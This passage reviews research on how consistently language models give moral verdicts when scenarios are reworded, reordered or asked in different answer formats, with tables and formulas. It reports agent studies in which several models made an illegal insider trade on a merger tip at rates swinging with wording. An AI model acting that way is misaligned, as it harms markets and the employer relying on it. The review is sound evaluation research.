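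Reordering can also improve answers. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that clause order affected performance on every problem type it tested, and that shuffling the clauses helped on one. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), reversing the premises made most models less likely to commit fallacies, as it often does with people.

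None of these tasks involves a moral verdict. A four-sentence layoff case has no long chain of rules, so the difficulty that Chen and colleagues identified should mostly disappear. But order could still change the verdict in a close moral case, because there may be no right answer that careful reasoning would reach from any order, as there is in a logic puzzle.

### Earlier cases in the same conversation

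When a model judges several cases in one conversation, its earlier answers become part of its input. *AMEL* (2026) reports that a run of mostly positive or mostly negative verdicts shifts a model's later judgments. In a comparison that used code reviews rather than moral cases, replacing the earlier verdicts with factual questions, such as the capital of France, produced a smaller shift. This suggests that the content of the history matters more than its length.

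*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations how responsible patients were for their own illness and who should receive treatment, either in one long conversation or with each question on its own. Changing the format moved some answers up and others down, and no model's answers all moved in the same direction. The paper's main conclusions held in both formats. This is reassuring about the averages, but a study of structural consistency would still count any verdicts reversed by shifts in either direction.

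*TPvG* (2026) found a larger difference in a moral task that measures how much money a model keeps. Most of the eleven models kept more when they made a sequence of decisions than when they decided once. The answer format also changed, and in some sequences the models were told about the consequences of their choices, so the difference can't be attributed to sequence alone.

Putting many cases into a single prompt doesn't avoid the problem. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave models batches of items to process together and found that accuracy depended on the order of the items. More than half of the models did worst when items with the most common label were in the middle. Giving each version of a scenario its own conversation removes all these influences.

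### "50" and "fifty"

Writing a number in digits or in words could affect readers differently for several reasons. Digits stand out in a paragraph and are easy to compare, while a long number in words, such as "forty-seven thousand three hundred and twelve", is hard to hold in mind. Digits also show size at a glance, since "1,000,000" is visibly longer than "100", while "one million" and "one hundred" have the same number of letters. And "fifty" may sound more like an estimate than "50" does, so the two versions might not state quite the same fact. These are reasons to test whether the format changes verdicts, not evidence that it does, and under most of them the effect should be small for a number as small and familiar as fifty.

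For a language model, "50" and "fifty" are different tokens, and nothing built into the model marks them as equal. It learns the connection from text, where digits are common in tables and statistics and number words are common in stories. A model may therefore treat both as the same number and still associate a different tone with each. Many models also split long numbers into chunks of digits that may not match thousands and hundreds.

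Swapping other equivalent words can also change results. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" and changed nothing else, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original versions of the puzzles fell from 93% to 71%, while that of Qwen3.5-27B, a model from Alibaba, rose from 81% to 86%. These models were answering without extended reasoning, and words for directions are not numbers, so this is only a reason to take seriously the possibility that number format matters.

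Several changes that look like changes in number format alter more than the format. "50 employees" and "500 employees" are different quantities. "Ten percent of the workforce" and "50 employees" match only if the reader knows the company employs 500 people, and even then the percentage can prompt her to think about those who keep their jobs. "About four dozen" is an approximation.

The moral studies that vary number format also change something else; *The Context Sensitivity Paradox*, for example, changes the noun. Romero and colleagues have compared digits with number words in consumer judgments, but a shopper may care whether a label looks right, which has little to do with moral questions such as whether fifty people should lose their jobs.

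### An experiment that would isolate number format

A suitable experiment would present about forty moral scenarios in two versions each, one with every number in digits and one with every number in words. Each version would describe what happens to everyone involved, so that readers have no reason to treat either form as an estimate. The numbers should range from single digits to the thousands, because any effect of reading difficulty ought to grow as the numbers get longer.

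Each participant would see each scenario in only one format, half of them with numbers in digits and half with numbers in words. The main result would be the difference between formats in how often people choose each option, because a small shift barely changes the flip rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference around an even split, the study would need about 1,600 independent answers in each format, and somewhat more if answers from the same person or about the same scenario are correlated.

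After giving their verdict, participants would say how many people they thought would be harmed and whether they took that number to be exact. Their answers would help show whether "fifty" sounds more like an estimate than "50".

The experiment also needs a third version in which the quantity changes, for example from 50 to 500. Some respondents may ignore the number, so their verdicts would be the same whether it was written in digits or words. If verdicts changed with the tenfold increase but not with the format, that would show that people had used the number and that the way it was written made little difference.

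The same texts would work for testing language models, if researchers present each text in a new conversation and repeat it many times at a fixed temperature. They should analyze the scenarios separately as well as together, since digits might make a model harsher about layoffs but more lenient about medical risks.

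## How often do language models change their verdict when a scenario is reworded?

Researchers who reword moral scenarios for language models have found anything from a change in a few percent of verdicts to an almost complete reversal. The low figures come mostly from studies that ask for a judgment, while the high ones come from studies in which the model acts as an agent, carrying out a task with software tools. The studies also differ in how much text they change and how they count changed verdicts.

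### Everyday conflicts from Reddit

The largest of them is the Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva. They gave their 2,939 dilemmas, posted between January and March 2025, to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. All four models now have successors. For each post, a model had to blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or answer that it needed more information. Each model judged the original three times at temperature 0.4, and then eleven versions edited by a fifth model.

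Of the eleven edits, three were the surface edits described earlier, two changed the narration, and six added or replaced a sentence to make one side look better or worse. Two reviewers audited 100 of the edited posts and agreed that every one kept the core conflict. Overall, one reviewer passed 99 of them and the other passed 95.

The flip rates compare each edited post with the majority verdict on the original.

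| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion cues | Stated noise floor | Comparable floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% |

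The stated floor counts posts on which the three runs did not all agree. The last column applies the earlier conversion to each model to show how often a new run of the same text would differ from the majority verdict.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's conclusion that the surface flips are largely noise depends on DeepSeek V3, whose noise floor of 13.4% raises the average. GPT-4.1 flipped 7.3% of its verdicts against a stated floor of 3.9%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also exceeded its floor. Measured against the comparable floor, three of the four models changed their verdicts more often than repetition explains, GPT-4.1 by almost five points or more and Qwen2.5 by at least one. DeepSeek V3 is the only model for which noise could account for all the flips.

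GPT-4.1 changed its verdict less often than the other models when given the same text again, but about as often as they did when the text was edited. Repeating a question is therefore a poor way to predict how a model will respond to an edited version.

The surface flips went in each direction about equally often, so they hardly changed how often the models blamed the narrator. They were also concentrated in certain dilemmas, and 59% of the dilemmas had none. If that figure covers all four models and all three edits, randomly scattered flips would have left only about 39% without any.

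Verdicts that blamed nobody or everybody changed most often, and those that blamed the other party changed least. The exact rates are doubtful because the paper gives two figures for "no one at fault", 30.2% and 54.0%, and reports an overall average of 12.4% when its rates by category imply at least 18%. But the ranking is plausible, because a conflict in which nobody clearly did wrong is closer to a tie.

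A separate analysis supports this. The researchers ran 200 unedited posts fifteen times each and measured how widely the verdicts varied. Posts with more variation were more likely to flip after an edit, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. (The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71.)

### Was it the point of view?

The two point-of-view edits flipped 24.3% of verdicts, three times as many as the surface edits. One retold the post in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person", and flipped 27.3%. The other kept the first person but removed Reddit's vocabulary, and flipped 21.3%. For example, it changed "AITA [Am I the asshole] for saying spousal love is conditional?" to "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?"

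The second edit barely changes the point of view, since the posts were already in the first person. A likelier cause is that the researchers changed the question and the answer labels along with the text. The models chose among Reddit's labels, such as "You're the Asshole", for the original posts, and among labels such as "At_Fault" for the first-person versions. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday is at fault without being an asshole, so a model could change its label without changing its judgment. The 24.3% therefore includes the effects of both the narration and the answer format, which the study can't separate.

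The persuasion cues flipped 10.8% of verdicts. The share of verdicts blaming only the narrator rose by 4.3 percentage points when the narrator reported that other people disapproved. It also rose by 1.9 points when the narrator claimed to have done nothing wrong, although the researchers had designed that sentence to lower it. In one post, a narrator questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one in the original post. After the edit replaced his closing question about whether he was wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. A reader could reasonably take that sentence as evidence that he won't reconsider.

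### Same post, different instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied how they asked for the verdict, without editing the posts. The main study asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. When they asked for the explanation first, 22.8% of verdicts on 100 posts changed. When they moved the instructions into the system message, a separate block of text that developers use for standing instructions, 22.5% changed. Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. They describe the moved instructions as identical, but the printed prompts show that the system-message version also shortened the definitions of the labels.

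A third variation gave the models the post with no instructions, and 55% of verdicts changed. The share of replies that put the narrator alone at fault fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, as the models mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. Some of those changes are probably sorting errors, because a smaller model assigned each free-form reply to a category. In a check of 59 replies, it agreed with one human rater on 47.5% and with the other on 55.9%. It labeled 40% of replies "no verdict", compared with 15% to 19% for the humans.

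The paper concludes that these protocol choices matter more than any change to the posts. That may be right, but its figures for protocol changes and post changes aren't directly comparable. For the protocol tests, the researchers chose equal numbers of posts from four verdict categories. In the full collection, 55.6% of verdicts blame the other party, and those verdicts are the most stable. The protocol sample therefore has a far higher share of close cases, which would raise the flip rate for any kind of change, and even for unchanged text.

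Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference to its consistency. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured protocols in 67.8% of cases without extended thinking and 69.2% with it. DeepSeek V3 did so in 58.6% of cases and DeepSeek R1, a version trained to reason, in 61.3%.

### Paraphrase tests on newer models

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested whether reasoning affects how models respond to paraphrase. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B were each run in an instant mode and in a thinking mode, where they reason before answering. Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings, and the models gave a yes-or-no verdict on each.

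Qwen3.5 gave the same verdict on both wordings for all ten pairs in both instant and thinking modes. GPT-5.5 and Gemini matched on nine pairs in both modes, while Claude and DeepSeek matched on ten in instant mode and nine in thinking mode. Ten pairs are too few to support Madur's rejection of the hypothesis that rewording causes a meaningful number of flips. With nine matches in ten pairs, the exact 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate is about 0.55 to nearly 1, and even ten matches are compatible with a true rate of 0.69. Verdicts also varied across three runs of the same text on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios in the full benchmark, so chance could have produced a single mismatch.

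In thinking mode, Claude also averaged only 33 thinking tokens per reply, compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Many of the benchmark's scenarios, such as the trolley problem, appear in textbooks and blogs, so a model could have learned the usual answer and recognized the case in either wording. Madur raises this concern about the classic scenarios in general but did not test whether it explains the paraphrase results.

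Two other studies from 2026 also found small effects. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, three models chose between two options in medical dilemmas. The researchers paraphrased one phrase at a time, such as a statement of what the patient wanted, at five levels of intensity, and ran each version ten times at temperature 1. The average flip rate stayed below 9% at every level, compared with 3% when the text was unchanged.

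The paper calls these rates statistically indistinguishable, but that doesn't show they are equal, and a rate near 9% would be three times the baseline. The control condition is more informative. When the new phrase reversed the patient's preference, the flip rate rose sharply, so the models weren't giving steady answers simply because they ignored the phrases.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), from October, used 262 reworded prompts. In one, a dog and a watercolor are out in the rain, and the model decides which to move under an awning first. Two other models separately checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning and constraints, read as natural English and really changed the wording. None of the four tested models showed a statistically reliable change in how often it put the dog, or its counterpart in other prompts, first. Individual verdicts could still have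 flipped in opposite directions and canceled out. The paper limits its conclusion to the kind of rewrites it tested.

### A trader with a tip

The results look very different for agents. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) counted how often each of seven models made an illegal trade in a scenario that other researchers had published in 2023. The model plays a trading agent for a struggling company, gets a tip about an unannounced merger, and must decide whether to trade on it.

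The researchers tested nine kinds of change. Seven altered one feature each: the AI system's name, the company's name, the manager's name, the stock's name, the formatting, the tool names or the wording. Another changed the tool names and wording together, and the last changed everything at once. They ran each version 300 times at temperature 0.7.

Four models sometimes broke the law, and how often they did so depended heavily on the version of the scenario. The gap between the highest and lowest rates was 88.7 percentage points for Llama 3.3, 71.3 for Mistral Small 3.2, 70.7 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 48.7 for Qwen3. When the researchers repeated a batch of 300 runs six times with the same text, the rates varied by only 3 to 10 points, about as much as expected by chance for samples of that size.

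Cramér's V measured how strongly decisions were associated with the version of the scenario, for each kind of change. Renaming the stock, the tools, the AI system or the manager had effects of 0.11 to 0.16. Changing the company name or the formatting had effects of 0.20 to 0.25. Changes to wording, alone or in combination, all had effects above 0.53.

According to an earlier report on the experiment, *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025), Llama 3.3 made the illegal trade in 43% of runs when its employer was called Meridian Partners and in 88% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. It is hard to see how a company's name could justify a difference of 45 points. These figures don't match the 2026 paper, which attributes the whole range, from 0% to 88.7%, to company names.

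The changes in wording are less clearly harmless. In the original, the tip is that the stock "will skyrocket". In one full rewrite, it "should jump significantly", which sounds smaller and less certain. The rewrite also moves the announcement to tomorrow and increases the loss on the stock from 7% to 8%. An agent weighing a crime against the survival of its company could respond to such details. The largest effects in the study therefore partly reflect changes in the facts, and nobody has measured how much.

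### The models that always refused

Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never traded on the insider tip in 27,000 runs with altered text. Libert and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may reject insider trading however someone describes it. Or developers may have trained them to recognize this published scenario and refuse, in which case they might not refuse in an unfamiliar one. All the altered versions keep the recognizable story, so the results fit both explanations.

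Aithos Foundation's follow-up, *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, examined familiarity more closely by running 200 new versions of the scenario, fifty in each of four length groups, 100 times each. Claude Sonnet 4 still refused every time. Llama 3.3 broke the law in more than 85% of runs on the published text and almost never on much shorter versions. Qwen 3 did so in about 31% of runs on the published text, at similar rates on versions of about the same length, and almost never on much shorter or longer ones.

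Familiarity with the scenario might make some models behave worse. The researchers suspect, but have not shown, that Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 saw it during training and learned to continue the story as published, with the agent making the trade. Some older models also behaved worst when the wording was close to the published text, and exposure can't explain this for models whose training data ended before publication. The original wording may simply be more likely to elicit the illegal trade. Length is another problem, because a much shorter version may leave out some of the pressure on the agent.

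Libert and colleagues wrote three new scenarios to avoid the problem of familiarity:

- An agent monitoring a chemical leak decides whether to intervene before it has approval.
- A support agent decides whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer.
- A bank's agent decides whether to answer a question about data policy directly or send a link.

The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of seriousness and ran every combination 100 times on nine models. The largest gap between two paraphrases of the same scenario at the same level was 99 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 97 for GPT-5.4 and 46 for Mistral Large, the smallest of the nine. Chance would rarely produce a gap much over 20 points, even as the largest across all fifteen combinations of scenario and level. The paper reports no check by independent readers that the paraphrases meant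 the same thing.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are later models from two companies whose earlier models refused the insider trade in every wording. Those refusals are therefore weak evidence that a company's models resist rewording in general. The earlier models may still have a firm rule against insider trading, since the new dilemmas have two defensible options and a rule against crime doesn't settle them. Separating the two explanations would require an unpublished scenario in which one option is plainly illegal.

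### Why do the results differ so much?

Part of the difference comes from the way researchers count. The Reddit study averages over all edits, while the agent study's headline figures describe the two paraphrases that differ most. Libert and colleagues also report a stability score $S$ based on all five paraphrases, from which a comparable figure follows. Two paraphrases picked at random disagree more often than two runs of the same text, and the average excess is

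$$0.6\,(1-S)^2$$

For Llama 3.3 on the bank's scenario, $S$ is 0.59, which adds about ten percentage points to the flip rate. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the sales scenario, $S$ is 0.76, which adds about 3.5 points, similar to the excess for surface edits in the Reddit study. A worst case of 99 points still matters to anyone who deploys an agent, because they usually use only one wording.

The effect of rewording also depends on the model. In the insider-trading experiment, seven models read the same texts, and the effect of changing the texts ranged from nothing to a near-reversal. But differences between models can't be the whole explanation, because two models were consistent in one study and inconsistent in another. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave matching answers on at least nine of Madur's ten pairs in both modes, but had a gap of 70.7 points in the insider-trading test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally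 well on those pairs, but had the largest gap in the new agent scenarios.

Models may change their verdict more often when they are close to indifferent between the options. The Reddit study gives this some support, since verdicts flipped more often on posts with more varied verdicts. That is only a correlation, and no study has deliberately made the choice in a scenario closer and then reworded it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fits the pattern in one respect, because it answered the bank customer's question directly in nearly every run, at every level of seriousness, so its 99-point gap must come from a different scenario.

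A gap that large doesn't look like ordinary indifference, though. The model almost always acts on one paraphrase and almost never on the other, so repeating either text would make it seem certain. If the decision depended on a single token, moving its probability from 1% to 99% at temperature 0.7 would require the difference between the two scores to change by about 6.4, compared with a lead of 1 in the earlier layoff example. Either the paraphrase had a strong effect on the scores, or a small early difference grew as the model wrote its reply, but we can't tell which from the published rates.

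The insider-trading effects rise with the number of changed words, but the amount of changed text may not be the cause, because the kind of change also differs. Wording carries information that a stock's name doesn't. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* comes closer to testing the amount of change directly, because its five levels of paraphrase alter the same phrases more or less heavily. The correlation between paraphrase intensity and flip rate was only 0.046. However, the researchers left the rest of each case unchanged, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of rewriting a whole scenario.

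No one has tested whether asking a model to act makes it less consistent than asking it to judge. The agent studies use longer texts and new or unusual scenarios, and the model has to call a tool or hold back, any of which could contribute to inconsistency. A direct test would give the same model the same reworded scenarios, asking whether the trade is acceptable in half of the runs and letting the model make the trade in the other half. Both conditions would need repeated runs of unchanged text, since responses to the two kinds of request may vary by different amounts even without rewording.

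## How much of the inconsistency comes from the way the answer is requested?

A model can give a different verdict on the same scenario when only the question after it changes. A researcher can reverse the options, rename "A" and "B", or ask whether the model opposes the layoff instead of whether it approves. These changes don't make a surface pair, because the scenario stays the same. But every study of surface pairs has to use some answer format, and a model's tendencies with that format can affect the score.

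The sampling formula shows how a habit of favoring one label can change the answer often in a close case but rarely in a clear one. Suppose a model chooses between "A. Dismiss the division" and "B. Keep everyone on", and a habit left over from training adds 1 to the score of "A", whatever "A" stands for. If the two options otherwise score the same, the model recommends dismissal in 73% of runs at temperature 1, but in only 27% if the researcher swaps the two texts. If the facts of the case add 5 to the score for dismissal, its lead is 6 in the first arrangement and 4 in the second, so the model recommends it in 99.8% and 98.2% of runs.

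### Swapping the letters, the texts or both

Scherrer and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2023 by using six question forms, which combined three ways of answering with two orders of the options. A model chose between "A" and "B", repeated the action it preferred, or answered yes or no when asked whether it preferred one action to the other.

In *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024), Zhou, Guo and colleagues used the same scenarios to find out which part of the format was responsible for the inconsistency. A model $M$ is symmetrically consistent if it picks the same action after the options $x$ and $y$ swap places, so that $M(x,y) = M(y,x)$. They swapped the options in three ways: exchanging the texts while "A" stayed above "B", exchanging only the letters, and moving each whole line with its letter.

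A model that ignores the content leaves a recognizable pattern of scores. This table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the chosen action stays the same, first for two imaginary models and then for two real ones on the 680 scenarios with no clear answer:

| Change | Always picks the first line | Always picks "B" | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts swapped | 0 | 0 | 31.9 | 18.7 |
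| Letters swapped | 100 | 0 | 88.2 | 10.7 |
| Whole lines swapped | 0 | 100 | 39.6 | 90.0 |

Gemma 2B mostly chose answers by position, and Llama 2 13B mostly chose the same letter. A researcher who swapped only whole lines would have found Llama 2 highly consistent, because each letter moves with its answer. Mixtral 8x7B, a model of the same generation, didn't have this problem and scored between 86% and 88% on all three swaps. For the open models, Zhou and colleagues took the most probable letter as the answer, which exaggerates slight preferences just as a temperature of zero does.

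They then tried to remove the biases from the score. Their measure of position bias, $D_{pos}$, adds up how far the consistency rate under the letter swap diverges from the rates under the other two swaps. The measure of label bias, $D_{sel}$, does the same starting from the whole-line swap. The corrected score averages the three rates after multiplying each by an adjustment:

| Change | Multiplier |
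|---|---|
| Texts swapped | $1 - 0.1\,(D_{pos} + D_{sel})$ |
| Letters swapped | $1 - 0.1\,(D_{sel} - D_{pos})$ |
| Whole lines swapped | $1 - 0.1\,(D_{pos} - D_{sel})$ |

The signs in the correction formula appear to be reversed. A tendency to choose by position already raises the score for swapped letters, and the formula raises it again. The formula also lowers the score for swapped texts, which both biases have already lowered. Because the correction has a weight of only 0.1, this has little effect. The twelve models averaged 60.7% after correction and 61.7% before it on ambiguous scenarios, and 84.8% and 85.2% on the 687 scenarios with a clear answer. A model that always answered "B" would still score about a third. The three separate rates are more informative than the corrected average.

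Removing the letters increased consistency more. On ambiguous scenarios, GPT-3.5 Turbo's consistency averaged 53.9% when it answered with "A" or "B" and was 71.6% when it had to repeat its chosen action instead.

### "Case 1" or "(A)"

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed how such habits can produce a false finding about models' values. They repeated a 2024 study by Takemoto based on the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Each scenario describes two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", that endanger groups differing in features such as age, sex and number. Takemoto had used language models' choices between the cases to estimate how much each feature influenced those choices.

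Oh and Demberg reproduced the published results for Llama 2 7B on 50,000 scenarios. They then replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", and nearly all the estimated preferences reversed. With the new labels, the model almost always chose "(B)" or refused to answer.

A flaw in Takemoto's scenarios made a model that always answers "(B)" appear to have preferences. When the two groups differed in size, choosing Case 1 saved the larger group about three times out of four. It also saved pets instead of people about three times out of four, and old people instead of young ones. A program that printed "Case 1" every time would therefore have seemed to prefer larger groups, pets and old people. Oh and Demberg generated new scenarios in which each feature was equally likely to appear in either case.

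They ran four models on the balanced scenarios at temperature 0.6 and counted how often a changed format changed the choice:

| Change to the original format | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| Case numbers swapped | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Descriptions swapped | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
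| Two vertical bars between sections | 25% | 12% | 28% | 11% |

They did not repeat the original prompt unchanged, so we don't know how often the answers would flip by chance. The flip rate in the last row is a rough upper limit, because changing a prompt normally can't produce fewer flips than repeating it. By that standard, relabeling the options changed more of Llama 3.1's choices than chance would, though chance accounts for some of the 20%.

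The Mistral column fits a bias toward position better than a bias toward a particular label, which is how Oh and Demberg read it. If Mistral were biased toward the label "Case 1", its choice should change when the case numbers are swapped, but it rarely did. Its choice changed when the descriptions traded places, as expected from a position bias.

Across all sixteen formats, Llama 3.1 made the same choice in only 12.6% of dilemmas. In control scenarios, where one option killed people and the other spared them, its choice was the same across formats in 64.5%. With "Case" labels, it chose to spare the people 99% of the time on average, so it could follow the instructions. The inconsistency could mean that the larger models fail at moral reasoning, as Oh and Demberg conclude, or that they have no settled preference between, for example, an old man and a young woman, and so choose by label. Either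 way, the results show that a preference estimated from one format may be produced by that format.

### Asking whether the model approves and whether it opposes

All of these models are now old. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations, mostly different reasoning settings of the same models. Huang made 1,353,104 calls, each in a new conversation at temperature 1. The twenty dilemmas come from a study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder that compared models with people, and nineteen are used word for word. They include assisted dying, redistributing money and sacrificing one person for others. In each, one option breaks a moral rule for a better outcome and the other keeps the rule. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main analysis uses the other eighteen.

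The basic unit is a flip pair, two questions about the same decision in which "yes" and "no" trade meanings. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve of the layoff?" in 30% of runs, and "no" to "Do you oppose the layoff?" in 90%. Both answers favor the layoff. Let $p_+$ be the probability of favoring it when that requires "yes", here 0.3, and $p_-$ the probability when it requires "no", here 0.9. Then

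$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1 = 0.2, \qquad b = p_+ - p_- = -0.6$$

The sum, $z$, estimates the model's stance, from −1 (always against the layoff) to +1 (always for it). A habit of saying "no" lowers $p_+$ and raises $p_-$, so its effects on the sum tend to cancel. The difference, $b$, estimates that habit, because a real opinion about the layoff moves both probabilities in the same direction. Here the model slightly favors the layoff and has a strong tendency to say "no". A model that always answered "no" would have a $b$ of −1 and a $z$ of 0, which would look like a neutral stance only because its answers contain no information about the layoff.

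Across the two questions, the share of "yes" answers is $(1+b)/2$. A respondent who treats approving and opposing as opposites answers "yes" half the time, whatever she thinks of layoffs. The model in the example answers "yes" 20% of the time.

### Splitting Claude Sonnet 4.5's contrast

With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a difference of −0.91, the largest of any configuration. It answered "yes" to fewer than 5% of the questions, whether they asked if it approved or opposed. If these counted as two versions of the same question, the flip rate would be at least 83 percentage points above the noise floor, because the excess over that floor is the square of the shift.

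This figure comes from prompts that ended with an instruction to answer "yes or no", in that order. The model could have been drawn to the word "no" or to whichever answer came last. Huang separated the two by also printing "no or yes". Let $d_{yes}$ be the difference when "yes" comes first and $d_{no}$ the difference when "no" does. Then

$$d_{yes} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(d_{yes}+d_{no})}_{\text{word}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(d_{yes}-d_{no})}_{\text{position}}$$

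The average of the two orders measures the preference for a word, which has the same effect in both. Half the gap between the orders measures the preference for a position, which favors "no" in one order and "yes" in the other. For Sonnet 4.5, the word term is −0.70 and the position term is −0.21, which add up to −0.91. Subtracting the position term instead gives a $d_{no}$ of −0.49. With "no" first, the model's preference for the last answer worked against its preference for "no", and the share of "yes" answers rose to about a quarter.

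Huang's estimates use only complete sets of four answers, one for each combination of question and order. For Sonnet 4.5, the decoding program could read all four answers in only 42.6% of the planned sets. If the unreadable answers came mostly from certain dilemmas or questions, the true figures could differ from these estimates.

A more basic objection is that approving and opposing aren't perfect opposites. A person with no settled view of the layoff could honestly answer "no" to both questions. Huang's best reply is that the preference was tied to the word "no" itself. It shrank when Sonnet 4.5 had to answer with arbitrary labels such as "1" and "2" instead of "yes" and "no", even though a model without a settled view would have had just as much reason to reject both descriptions under either format.

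### How GPT-5.6-Luna can look balanced

Averaging over both printed orders doesn't distinguish a bias toward the word "yes" from a tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes, because "yes" is always the affirmative verdict in a yes-or-no question. To separate these two possibilities, Huang replaced the words with neutral labels, as in "Answer only with a single letter: A for yes or B for no."

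Each dilemma then has eight forms, because the question can ask about approving or opposing, "A" can mean yes or no, and either yes or no can come first. Yes is labeled "A" in four forms, comes first in four, and favors breaking the rule in four. A preference for a letter, a position or a course of action therefore produces extra yes answers in four forms and extra no answers in the other four. If the model still answers yes more often than no across all eight forms, it favors yes itself.

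| Model, without reasoning | Yes/no difference | Word | Position | Affirmative verdict (A/B labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

GPT-5.6-Luna would pass an ordinary check, because its answers to the "approve" and "oppose" questions were close to consistent. But with neutral labels, it gave the affirmative answer about 71% of the time, while a consistent respondent would give it 50% of the time. This is a preference of +0.42 (95% interval +0.27 to +0.58). The preference also appeared with four other pairs of labels and at all three reasoning settings, ranging from +0.16 to +0.42. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern, with a smaller preference of +0.26.

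It is less clear why the preference didn't show up in the yes-or-no questions. "Yes" also gives the affirmative verdict, so a general preference for affirming should have appeared in Luna's word term. Luna may also tend to avoid the word "yes", which would cancel out the preference. Or the preference may arise only when the model has to translate its verdict into a label. Huang describes the preference as hidden beneath the near-zero result, which fits the first explanation, but these comparisons don't rule out the second.

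The preference also depends on how the researcher reverses the question. In a follow-up, Huang reworded the whole question instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose". In the layoff case, that would mean asking whether the manager should dismiss the workers and, separately, whether she should keep them. Luna's preference for the affirmative fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that includes zero, while its word term went from −0.03 to −0.29. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 moved further toward "no", to −0.94 and −0.96. The +0.42 therefore applies to only one type of question, and Huang limits the claim to that type.

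### Ratings on different scales

Huang asked the models to rate each option, with questions such as "How morally acceptable is it to…?", rather than answer yes or no. The scale ran to 10 or to 100, its high end meant acceptable or unacceptable, the question used one of three wordings, and the model rated either the rule-breaking option or its alternative, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 versions. The stance, $\theta$, is the average acceptability of the rule-breaking option minus that of the alternative, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the averages are 0.7 and 0.4, $\theta$ is 0.3.

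On an axis from −1 to +1, the estimates varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent versions, depending on the configuration. Only about a tenth of this variation was noise from repeating the same question. Most of the rest came from the wording and from which end of the scale meant acceptable. The choice between a 10-point and a 100-point scale accounted for 2% to 3%. The models ranked the dilemmas in largely the same order whichever version Huang used.

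Huang compares this spread with yes-or-no biases of up to 0.9 and concludes that ratings are more reliable. They probably are, though the two numbers measure different things. The spread is how much estimates typically vary across many versions, while the yes-or-no bias is the gap between two opposite questions. Ratings could also share a bias caused by something that stayed the same in all 24 versions.

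### Resistant to the format, or just settled?

A small yes-or-no bias can mean two things. The model may be resistant to the format, or its opinion on these particular dilemmas may be too strong for the format to matter. Huang separates the two with an S-shaped curve that links the stance from the ratings to the probability of endorsing an option:

$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

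Here $m$ is how far the format shifts the model, in the same units as its stance, and $s$ is how gradually its answers change with its stance. When $s$ is small, the model switches abruptly from nearly always answering "against" to nearly always answering "for" as its stance crosses zero.

If a model has $m = 0.2$ and $s = 0.1$, and its stance on a dilemma is exactly 0, it endorses the option 88% of the time in one format and 12% in the other, a gap of 76 points. If its stance is 0.8, it endorses the option more than 99.7% of the time in both formats. A researcher who tested the same model only on dilemmas like the second would wrongly conclude that it ignores the format.

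Three configurations with small average biases turned out to be quite different:

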